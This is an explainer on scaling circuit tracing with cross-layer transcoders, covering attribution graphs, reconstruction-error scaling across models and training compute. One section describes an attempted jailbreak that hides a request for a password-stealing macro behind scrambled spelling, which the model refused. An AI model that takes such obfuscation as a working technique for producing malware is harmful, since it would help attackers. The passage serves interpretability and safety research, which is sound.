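# Scaling circuit tracing to larger models, longer prompts and generated text

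## How circuit tracing works and what grows with scale

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output on a particular prompt. A researcher replaces part of the model with a large set of sparse units that people can label, then draws a graph of how the words of the prompt led to the output through those units. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained such units on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and gave a rule for connecting them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) extended the rule into the form that most later work follows. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025)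 applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

Developers train language models instead of programming them step by step, so nobody knows in advance how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. A researcher who already has a guess can test it with simpler tools, such as a classifier that detects one chosen concept in the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues think circuit tracing is mainly valuable for finding steps that nobody had guessed.

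### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP sublayer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which processes the information at each token separately. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$ the update is

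$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} = x^{\ell,t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}(x^{\ell,t};\, x^{\ell,1:t}), \qquad x^{\ell+1,t} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t})$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Every sublayer only adds to the vector. At any depth, then, the vector equals the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything that the sublayers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and speak of sublayers reading from it and writing to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next.

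Each attention head has two separable parts. One computes the attention pattern, a set of weights that set how much the current token draws on each earlier token. The other applies a fixed linear map to the information the head moves.

MLP neurons, the obvious units for an explanation, are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual account of this is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons often have non-zero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is actively firing.

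### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. In its per-layer form it computes

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the MLP reads and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output $y$. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder scales by the activation and adds to its estimate. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. There are often at least 32 times as many features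 as entries in $x$. To label a feature, researchers run the transcoder over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the feature, and look for what those passages share, by eye or with a language model.

Sparse autoencoders, an older method, have the same encoder-decoder structure as transcoders but reconstruct their own input, so they decompose what the model represents at one point. A transcoder suits circuit tracing because it imitates a step of the model's computation. Thousands of nonlinear neurons separate autoencoder features in different layers, whereas transcoder features replace those neurons and connect to one another directly.

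Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The estimate for layer 3, for instance, adds up contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3, and each of those layers has its own decoder matrix for layer 3.

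The extra decoders reduce repetition in the graph. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explains that similar features often emerge in several layers, so a graph built from per-layer transcoders shows the same concept many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. With the CLT, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. The simpler graph may mislead, because the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's. In the same example, the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn. This doesn't appear in the CLT graph and may be real.

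Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

In the penalty, $i$ runs over the features of a layer and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. The penalty includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate. Raising the constant $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active per token, which makes the graph more readable but the reconstruction worse.

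### The replacement model and its per-prompt version

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by a trained transcoder's estimate. Attention works as usual, but on altered inputs, because an error in one layer changes what later layers receive. These errors compound, so the final output can differ from the original model's by an amount that depends partly on how many features the transcoder has.

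To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and treat those weights as fixed numbers, which is called frozen attention. They also freeze normalisation, the step in which the model divides a vector by a measure of its size before passing it to a sublayer. Finally, at every layer and token, they add the reconstruction error $y - \hat{y}$ back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can say what they represent.

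The result is local, like a Taylor approximation. It matches the original at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Even where their outputs match, the two may use different mechanisms.

Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended where it did. For example, the 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph from Ameisen and colleagues showed almost no influence from the word "National". They suspect that the word acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which their method cannot trace.

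### The attribution graph

Once attention, normalisation and the errors are constants, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own JumpReLU. The input to any feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph records those contributions for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

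$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s}^{\,\ell} \cdot J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder into layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder, and the sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines all linear paths from the source's output at layer $\ell$ to the target's input. A path along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a path through an attention head multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's fixed map. If both features are on the same token and no path between them goes through a head, $J_\ell$ is the identity and the weight is the dot product of decoder and encoder.

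This example uses invented numbers and a model with three layers, a residual stream of three numbers and no normalisation. The prompt is the single token "Dallas". Feature D, in layer 1, responds to the name Dallas and has activation 2. Feature X, in layer 3, stands for Texas and has the encoder vector (1, 2, 0). D's decoder vectors are (0.5, 0, 0) into layer 1 and (0, 0.5, 0) into layer 2. Their dot products with X's encoder vector are 0.5 and 1, so the weight from D to X is 1.5 and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The true output of layer 2 minus the transcoder's estimate is (0.2, 0.4, 0), and this error node adds 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 to X's input. X's total input is 3 + 1 = 4, which is above its threshold of 1.5, so its activation is 4. The weights to the logit for "Austin" are 0.75 from X and 0.5 from D.

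| Source | Target | Calculation | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | D | given | 2 | 100% |
| D | X | 2 × 1.5 | 3 | 75% |
| Error, layer 2 | X | given error × encoder | 1 | 25% |
| X | "Austin" | 4 × 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| D | "Austin" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 | 25% |

If D were on an earlier token and could reach X only through a head that copied D's output with attention weight 0.5, the edge from D to X would halve to 1.5.

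The edges are exact for the prompt as it ran, but they are only a guide to what happens when something changes. In the example, switching D off leaves X with an input of 1, which is below its threshold, so X becomes inactive and the "Austin" logit falls from 4 to 0. Calculating from the edges alone would give 0.75. Researchers therefore check a graph by intervening on the original model.

The toy example corresponds to a real prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues found Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a direct shortcut. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar prompt on the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and raised the California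 features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. Such large multiples are common in this work. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they are necessary because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. If so, a successful swap is good evidence for a Texas step but weak evidence that the graph is complete.

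Software computes the edges by running one backward pass through the model for each target node, which yields every edge into that node. Each graph is specific to its prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how the model adds numbers in general.

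### Scores and pruning

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node sum to 1, as in the last column of the table. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through features and never through error nodes. In the toy graph, the route from token to D to "Austin" has strength 0.25, and the route through D and X has strength 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The error node accounts for the remaining 0.19, so the replacement score is 0.81. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. Only X has an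 error node among its inputs, and the completeness score is 0.93. Completeness gives partial credit for a node that features partly explain, whereas the replacement score counts only routes with no error nodes.

Pruning reduces the graph to a size a person can read. In the default procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, the software ranks nodes by influence and keeps those that together account for about 80% of it, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. On one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a 95% node threshold. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

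### What grows

Training a CLT takes more compute as the model gets deeper and wider. Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later layer, so the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the depth. A wider model also makes each vector longer.

A transcoder's dictionary size is the number of features it has, and covering more of the concepts that a model represents requires a larger dictionary. A larger dictionary takes more computing to train and has more features to label, but with a smaller one, error nodes make up more of the graph.

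A longer prompt makes graphs harder to compute, store and read. The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A full graph needs a separate backward pass for each active feature, and its table of edges grows with the square of the number of features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes graphs with nodes for every token as cumbersome to inspect and understand for long conversations.

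Generated text multiplies the work again, because each graph explains one next token. For a thousand-token answer, a researcher must either compute a thousand graphs and find a way to join them, or choose beforehand which tokens to explain.

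## Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model: reconstruction error as dictionaries grow

When Ameisen and colleagues introduced the CLT method in March 2025, they trained CLTs of various sizes to see how much a larger dictionary helps. They used two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The small model's first layer has no MLP, so its CLTs have 17 layers. The dictionaries ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features on the small model and from 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku.

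Reconstruction error fell on both models as the dictionaries grew. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5% of the MLP output, averaged over layers, with an L0 (average number of active features per token, summed over all layers) of 88. For the largest on Haiku, the error was 21.7% with an L0 of 235. Haiku's largest CLT had three times as many features as the small model's and nearly three times the L0, but its error was almost twice as high.

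### Why the two models do not give a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates error to dictionary size while everything else stays the same. If we plotted only the two best runs, error would seem to rise with the number of features. The likely reason is that Haiku is the more capable model and represents more concepts, and Ameisen and colleagues did find that its features stood for richer abstractions. But other things differed as well:

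- **Training data.** The 18-layer model had only pretraining, so its CLTs trained on pretraining text alone. Haiku's CLTs trained on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data.
- **Token budget.** The largest run on the small model used about 3 billion tokens and the largest on Haiku about 16 billion.
- **Sparsity penalty.** The penalty stayed constant across sizes on the small model. On Haiku the researchers raised it as the dictionary grew, because L0 would otherwise have gone up.

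Anthropic has also not published Haiku's depth or width, so nobody outside the company can plot error against model size from these runs.

Even within one model, the series mixes the effects of dictionary size and training length. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, a rule they describe as a rough best guess. On Haiku, L0 also fell as the dictionaries grew. Fewer active features normally means a higher error, so the Haiku series probably understates how much size alone would reduce the error.

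### Laws for sparse autoencoders and for one CLT

Researchers had already measured scaling laws for sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a team at OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4's activations with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$, so the team could vary it independently of the number of features $n$. With the constants that they fitted, the error is approximately

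$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

For a given $k$, the first term is a power of $n$ that falls more steeply when $k$ is larger. The second term does not contain $n$, so it sets a floor on the error however large the dictionary is. With $k = 32$, the exponent is −0.16 and the floor is 0.20. The error is then 0.36 with one million features and 0.30 with sixteen million. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the width of the model.

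The OpenAI team also varied the size of the subject model, the model under study. With $k$ fixed, larger subject models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between 0.12 and 0.18, for autoencoders trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, with steeper curves at higher $k$.

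These results apply to CLTs only by analogy, since an autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point while a CLT has to reproduce every MLP in the model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured CLTs directly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. They trained every CLT on the same 3.2 billion tokens. Their activation rule pools the features of all layers and keeps a fixed total number per token, 360 in the main runs. It ranks features by activation times decoder length, which measures how much each would write to the model.

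They then varied dictionary size and L0 one at a time. As the dictionary grew from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer (0.29 to 1.18 million in total), error fell in proportion to size to the power −0.16. As L0 grew from 180 to 720, error fell in proportion to L0 to the power −0.13. Doubling the dictionary reduces error by about 11%, and doubling L0 reduces it by about 9%. The CLT with 32,768 features per layer and an L0 of 360 has an error of 27.1%, which doubling the dictionary would reduce to about 24%.

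| Model | Source | Features | L0 | Training tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues | 10 million | 88 | about 3 billion | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 30 million | 235 | about 16 billion | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | 1.18 million | 360 | 3.2 billion | 27.1% |

At an exponent of −0.16, halving the error by size alone takes about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation from a measured range that covers only a factor of four, and an error floor like the one in the OpenAI formula would raise the number further. Zhuo and colleagues remark that the effect of dictionary size cannot be separated from that of L0 in the Anthropic results. This is a fair criticism of the Haiku series. On the 18-layer model L0 stayed roughly constant, but the larger dictionaries were trained for longer, which makes the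 effect of size hard to isolate there too.

In Qwen3-8B, reconstruction error was highest in the middle layers. With 10 active features in every layer, error was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. The pooled rule moved features towards the middle, giving 12 to 14 to most of layers 10 to 22, but this lowered the error in the five hardest layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that the more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. An average over layers therefore understates a CLT's error in the layers where a graph would show intermediate concepts.

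### What a lower error buys

In the most demanding test in the Anthropic study, Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement model without error terms and checked how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. The share of matches rose with dictionary size and reached 50% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model.

That figure depends on the choice of prompts. They are a random sample from an open collection of pretraining-style text, limited to cases where the model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. This filter makes the test harder than one on ordinary text because it removes tokens so easy to guess that even a poor replacement would get them right. It also removes every case in which the model was wrong. Even so, an average error of 11.5% was enough to change the top token half the time, which gives an idea of how errors in separate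 layers compound.

A smaller model needs far fewer features for a similar result. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Its CLT had 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and only 100 million training tokens. The prompts may have been easier than Anthropic's, so the nine-point lead over Anthropic's result doesn't mean much.

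Features were also more interpretable in larger dictionaries, according to two automated tests judged by a language model. The larger dictionaries had trained for longer, so the improvement reflects both size and training time.

The graphs also improved as the dictionaries grew. Ameisen and colleagues computed unpruned graphs for 260 prompts and found that the average replacement and completeness scores rose, with returns they describe as large but diminishing.

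Reconstruction error only partly predicts these scores. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. Among transcoders of the same kind, lower error correlated closely with a higher replacement score, but this relation did not hold across kinds. For example, adding a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output lowered the error of per-layer transcoders but did not improve the replacement score. The researchers think such connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. They also finetuned transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

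L0, the number of active features per token, also affects replacement scores. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on 100 prompts. The one with the highest error, 32.2%, had the second-best replacement score, 0.589, behind 0.617 for their own pooled rule. Its L0 was 452, compared with 360 or less for the others. More active features give influence more paths that avoid error nodes, so comparing replacement scores is of little use unless L0 is similar, or at least known.

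### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Changing the type of transcoder improved the graphs more than adding features did. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. On one example prompt, the CLT's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, while the completeness scores were nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78. On another, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

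The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, and a rough calculation explains most of this. Completeness measures single steps, while the replacement score depends on whole paths, and every extra step is another chance to run into an error node. If 80% of the influence at each step avoids error nodes, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of it. At 78% and 3.7 steps, the result is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These are close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The close match is partly luck, because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts, but the calculation suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from shorter paths and much less from better-explained steps.

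Per-layer graphs have long paths partly because per-layer transcoders need a separate feature each time the model amplifies the same information, whereas one cross-layer feature can cover every round. Amplification is needed because residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer in many language models, including the 18-layer one. The model divides by the vector's size before each sublayer reads it, so anything an early layer wrote fades unless later layers keep amplifying it.

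Comparing at equal numbers of features gives the CLT an advantage, because it has many more decoder weights and costs more to train. Ameisen and colleagues say that at equal training cost, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, using 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs. The CLTs still had better replacement scores for a given sparsity, and the same held on Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues add that the per-layer results were not dramatically worse, so per-layer transcoders remain a reasonable choice for someone who can't afford a CLT.

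### What a larger dictionary does not buy

A graph should also indicate how the model would respond if something changed. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in the original model and in the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on the unaltered prompt. For example, they altered a feature in an early layer. They kept the attention patterns frozen in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the unaltered activations from the altered ones in each model and compared the two resulting vectors.

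One layer after the intervention, the two vectors agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement then grew from layer to layer. Agreement in direction was about the same at all dictionary sizes, though slightly worse for the largest. Agreement in magnitude collapsed over several layers, more severely with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model, with its frozen normalisation, cannot.

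CLTs are trained to accurately reconstruct activations that the model produces on ordinary text. The loss does not reward responding correctly to a change, so there is no strong reason to expect that response to improve as reconstruction does.

In a more encouraging experiment from the same study, the researchers switched off every feature in the graph in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graph is fairly good at identifying which connections matter. However, each intervention covered only three layers. The researchers point out that direct connections between two features are almost certain to pass such a test, because the graph and the intervention use the same decoder, encoder and frozen attention weights. A more informative test is whether effects carry through a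 chain of several features, and the first experiment found that agreement declines with distance.

Larger dictionaries also have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Features became less general as the CLT grew, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on cases that more specific features cover. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

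This is compatible with the better interpretability ratings. A narrow feature may be easier to label, because the passages that activate it have more in common, and still be too specific for the question at hand. Someone studying how Haiku decides to say "during" has to find the relevant features and group them by hand. The grouping may need to change from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. A smaller CLT has broader features but leaves more of the computation in error nodes. The researchers think the solution is a dictionary with several levels of generality, and mention "Matryoshka" autoencoders, an existing design of this kind, as a candidate.

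### A request that the dictionary could not read

Although the average error is 21.7%, not every graph is about four-fifths complete. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an attempted jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It asks for an office macro that finds and steals passwords. The first four words are spelled normally, but the rest has random capitalization and added or scrambled letters, and the model refused the request.

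Tracing the graph backwards from the output should show how the model recognised the request as harmful. The refusal comes from features that are active at the start of the model's reply. Those features should receive input from features on the prompt, such as ones for passwords or malicious software, which should in turn receive input from the scrambled words.

In the actual graph, the computation could be traced only one step because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The CLT had not learned features for this kind of text, so it estimated the MLP outputs poorly. As a result, the graph cannot show whether the model decoded the scrambled words or responded to something else, such as the strange spelling itself. Frozen attention is a separate problem that hides how Haiku picks an option in a multiple-choice question.

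The researchers do not find the result surprising, since the prompt is far from typical text. It is a problem for safety work, though, because jailbreaks are often deliberately unusual. More features might not help much. A CLT is trained to lower its average error on its training data, so the extra features will mostly go to patterns that are common there. Adding scrambled requests to the training data seems a more direct remedy, but it would only cover the kinds of obfuscation that people had thought of. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many other cases, error nodes are so common in a graph that they block the tracing of important circuits.

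### What to expect on a larger model

These results suggest that larger models need more features for graphs of the same quality, and that the number needed grows quickly. If the exponent from Qwen3-8B applied to Haiku, halving Haiku's error of 21.7% would take more than 2 billion features instead of 30 million. This is only an illustration, because the exponent may well differ between models, and the autoencoder results suggest that it gets worse as models grow. Raising L0 also lowers the error, but it adds nodes to every graph.

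By the rough calculation above, the replacement score falls as paths get longer, even if each step is equally well explained, so deeper models should tend to score lower. Two studies give some evidence of this. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which have 12 and 16 layers. The CLTs missed 20–30% of the variance, and their graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Zhuo and colleagues had a similar error of 27% on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and a completeness score of 0.90, but a replacement score of only 0.62. The studies used different prompts and L0 values, so other explanations are possible.

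A given behaviour may also involve more features in a larger model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used per-layer transcoders on Qwen3 models of several sizes to study how they store and retrieve facts for an agent. When an answer was wrong, the method switched off 30 features for each of three stages and attributed the error to the stage with the largest effect. It identified the right stage in 76% of cases at 8 billion parameters and 70% at 14 billion. The paper suggests that the larger model spreads the computation over more features, so switching off 30 of them has less effect.

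Several measurements needed to settle these questions are missing. None of the CLT studies above varied the size of the subject model while keeping the training data, token budget and L0 the same, which is how the OpenAI team showed the effect for autoencoders. Such a study would need CLTs on a family of models. The largest public family, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers models of up to 27 billion parameters but provides CLTs only for those with 270 million and 1 billion. Zhuo and colleagues say that compute requirements kept them from training larger dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, so the exponent of −0.16 is untested above 1.18 million features. The perturbation results and the comparison with per-layer transcoders in the Anthropic study come from the 18-layer model, and it is not clear how far they apply to Haiku, let alone to a frontier model. These studies also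 do not measure how error on jailbreaks and other unusual prompts changes with dictionary size, since the malware request is a single example from one CLT.

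## Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 1B: the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder

Compute limited Zhuo and colleagues' work on Qwen3-8B. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Draye and colleagues reported how long it took to train one on Llama 3.2 1B. A simple formula nearly reproduces the Gemma estimates but predicts only about a seventh of the Llama training time.

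### Counting the parameters

Suppose a CLT has $F$ features in all, spread evenly over the $L$ layers of a model of width $d$. Every feature has one encoder vector of $d$ numbers, so the encoder has $Fd$ parameters. A feature in the first layer writes to all $L$ layers and needs $L$ decoder vectors, while a feature in the last layer needs only one. The average is $(L+1)/2$, which gives a total of

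$$P = Fd + Fd\,\frac{L+1}{2} = Fd\,\frac{L+3}{2}$$

A set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, or $2Fd$ parameters. The CLT therefore has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters.

If the total number of features stays the same, a CLT's size grows in proportion to the model's depth. If the number of features per layer stays the same, the total number of features also grows with depth, so the CLT's size grows roughly with the square of the depth.

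*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, gives 26 layers and a width of 2,304 for the 2B model, and 42 layers and a width of 3,584 for the 9B model. The table shows the formula's results for these two models, using the dictionary sizes Anthropic assumed, and for two CLTs that researchers have trained.

| Subject model | Layers | Width | Features in all | CLT parameters | Per-layer transcoder parameters |
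|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 1.05 million | 20 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 67 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 1.18 million | 94 billion | 9.7 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 403 billion | 36 billion |

In every row, the CLT is much larger than the model it explains. On Gemma 2 9B, it is more than 40 times as large.

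The CLT-Forge paper gives a higher figure for Llama 3.2 1B, 27.4 billion parameters. That example uses an expansion factor of 48 (48 features per layer for each entry in the residual stream vector), while the published run used 32. The paper's formula leaves out the decoder from each layer to itself.

### Anthropic's estimates for Gemma 2

Training uses each weight three times per token. The forward pass multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a sum. The backward pass does this twice more, once to work out how the loss depends on the layer's inputs and once for the weight itself. Each use is one multiplication and one addition, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token:

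$$C \approx 6\,P\,T$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens. The same rule works for ordinary language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that pretraining the largest Llama 3.1 model took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. With its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives the same number.

Ameisen and colleagues considered a CLT with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens for Gemma 2 2B, and one with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens for Gemma 2 9B.

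| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by the formula | $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Anthropic's estimate | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Anthropic's estimate in H100-hours | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The formula is about 5% too high in both cases, probably because of small differences in what each calculation counts. For example, the encoder's inputs come from the frozen subject model, so training doesn't need the gradient with respect to them.

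An H100-hour is one hour of computing on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. Ameisen and colleagues assumed that the chip runs at 50% efficiency, or $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second against a peak of about $10^{15}$. At that speed, $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations take 760,000 seconds, or 211 hours.

Training the CLT for the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute as training the one for the 2B model. The larger CLT has 2.5 times as many features and is trained on 3 times as many tokens, and these two choices account for a factor of 7.5. The shape of the model accounts for the other factor of 2.4, because the 9B model is 1.56 times as wide and its greater depth multiplies the CLT's parameters by another 1.55.

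Training each CLT would take 1% to 2% as much compute as training the underlying model. Google DeepMind trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, which by the same formula took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ and $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Doubling the number of features almost quadruples the training compute if the number of training tokens rises nearly in proportion, as it did in Anthropic's runs. If Qwen3-8B is a guide, the doubling reduces error by only about 11%. Zhuo and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed because the loss had levelled off by 3.2 billion tokens, and in that case doubling the features only doubles the compute.

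### The run on Llama 3.2 1B

The Gemma figures are estimates, and an actual training run helps check them. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer, about 1.05 million in all. They used 307 million tokens of web text in batches of 8,192. Training took 17 hours and 35 minutes on a single server with eight H100s, or about 141 H100-hours. They believe theirs was the first open-source implementation able to train a CLT on a model this size.

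At the end of training, the CLT explained 74.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Its L0 was 22.5, apparently per layer, which would mean about 360 active features per token across all 16 layers.

For this run the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take about 21 H100-hours at Anthropic's assumed 50% efficiency. The real run took almost seven times as long, so the chips used only about 7% of their peak capacity for the arithmetic that the formula counts. Several parts of the training system could account for the difference.

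### Storing the activations

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learns from the subject model's MLP inputs and outputs. Developers can run the subject model during training and use these activations immediately, or run it beforehand and save them to disk, which is called activation caching.

Running the subject model takes less than 2% as many operations as training the CLT. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running 300 million tokens through a model with about a billion parameters takes roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

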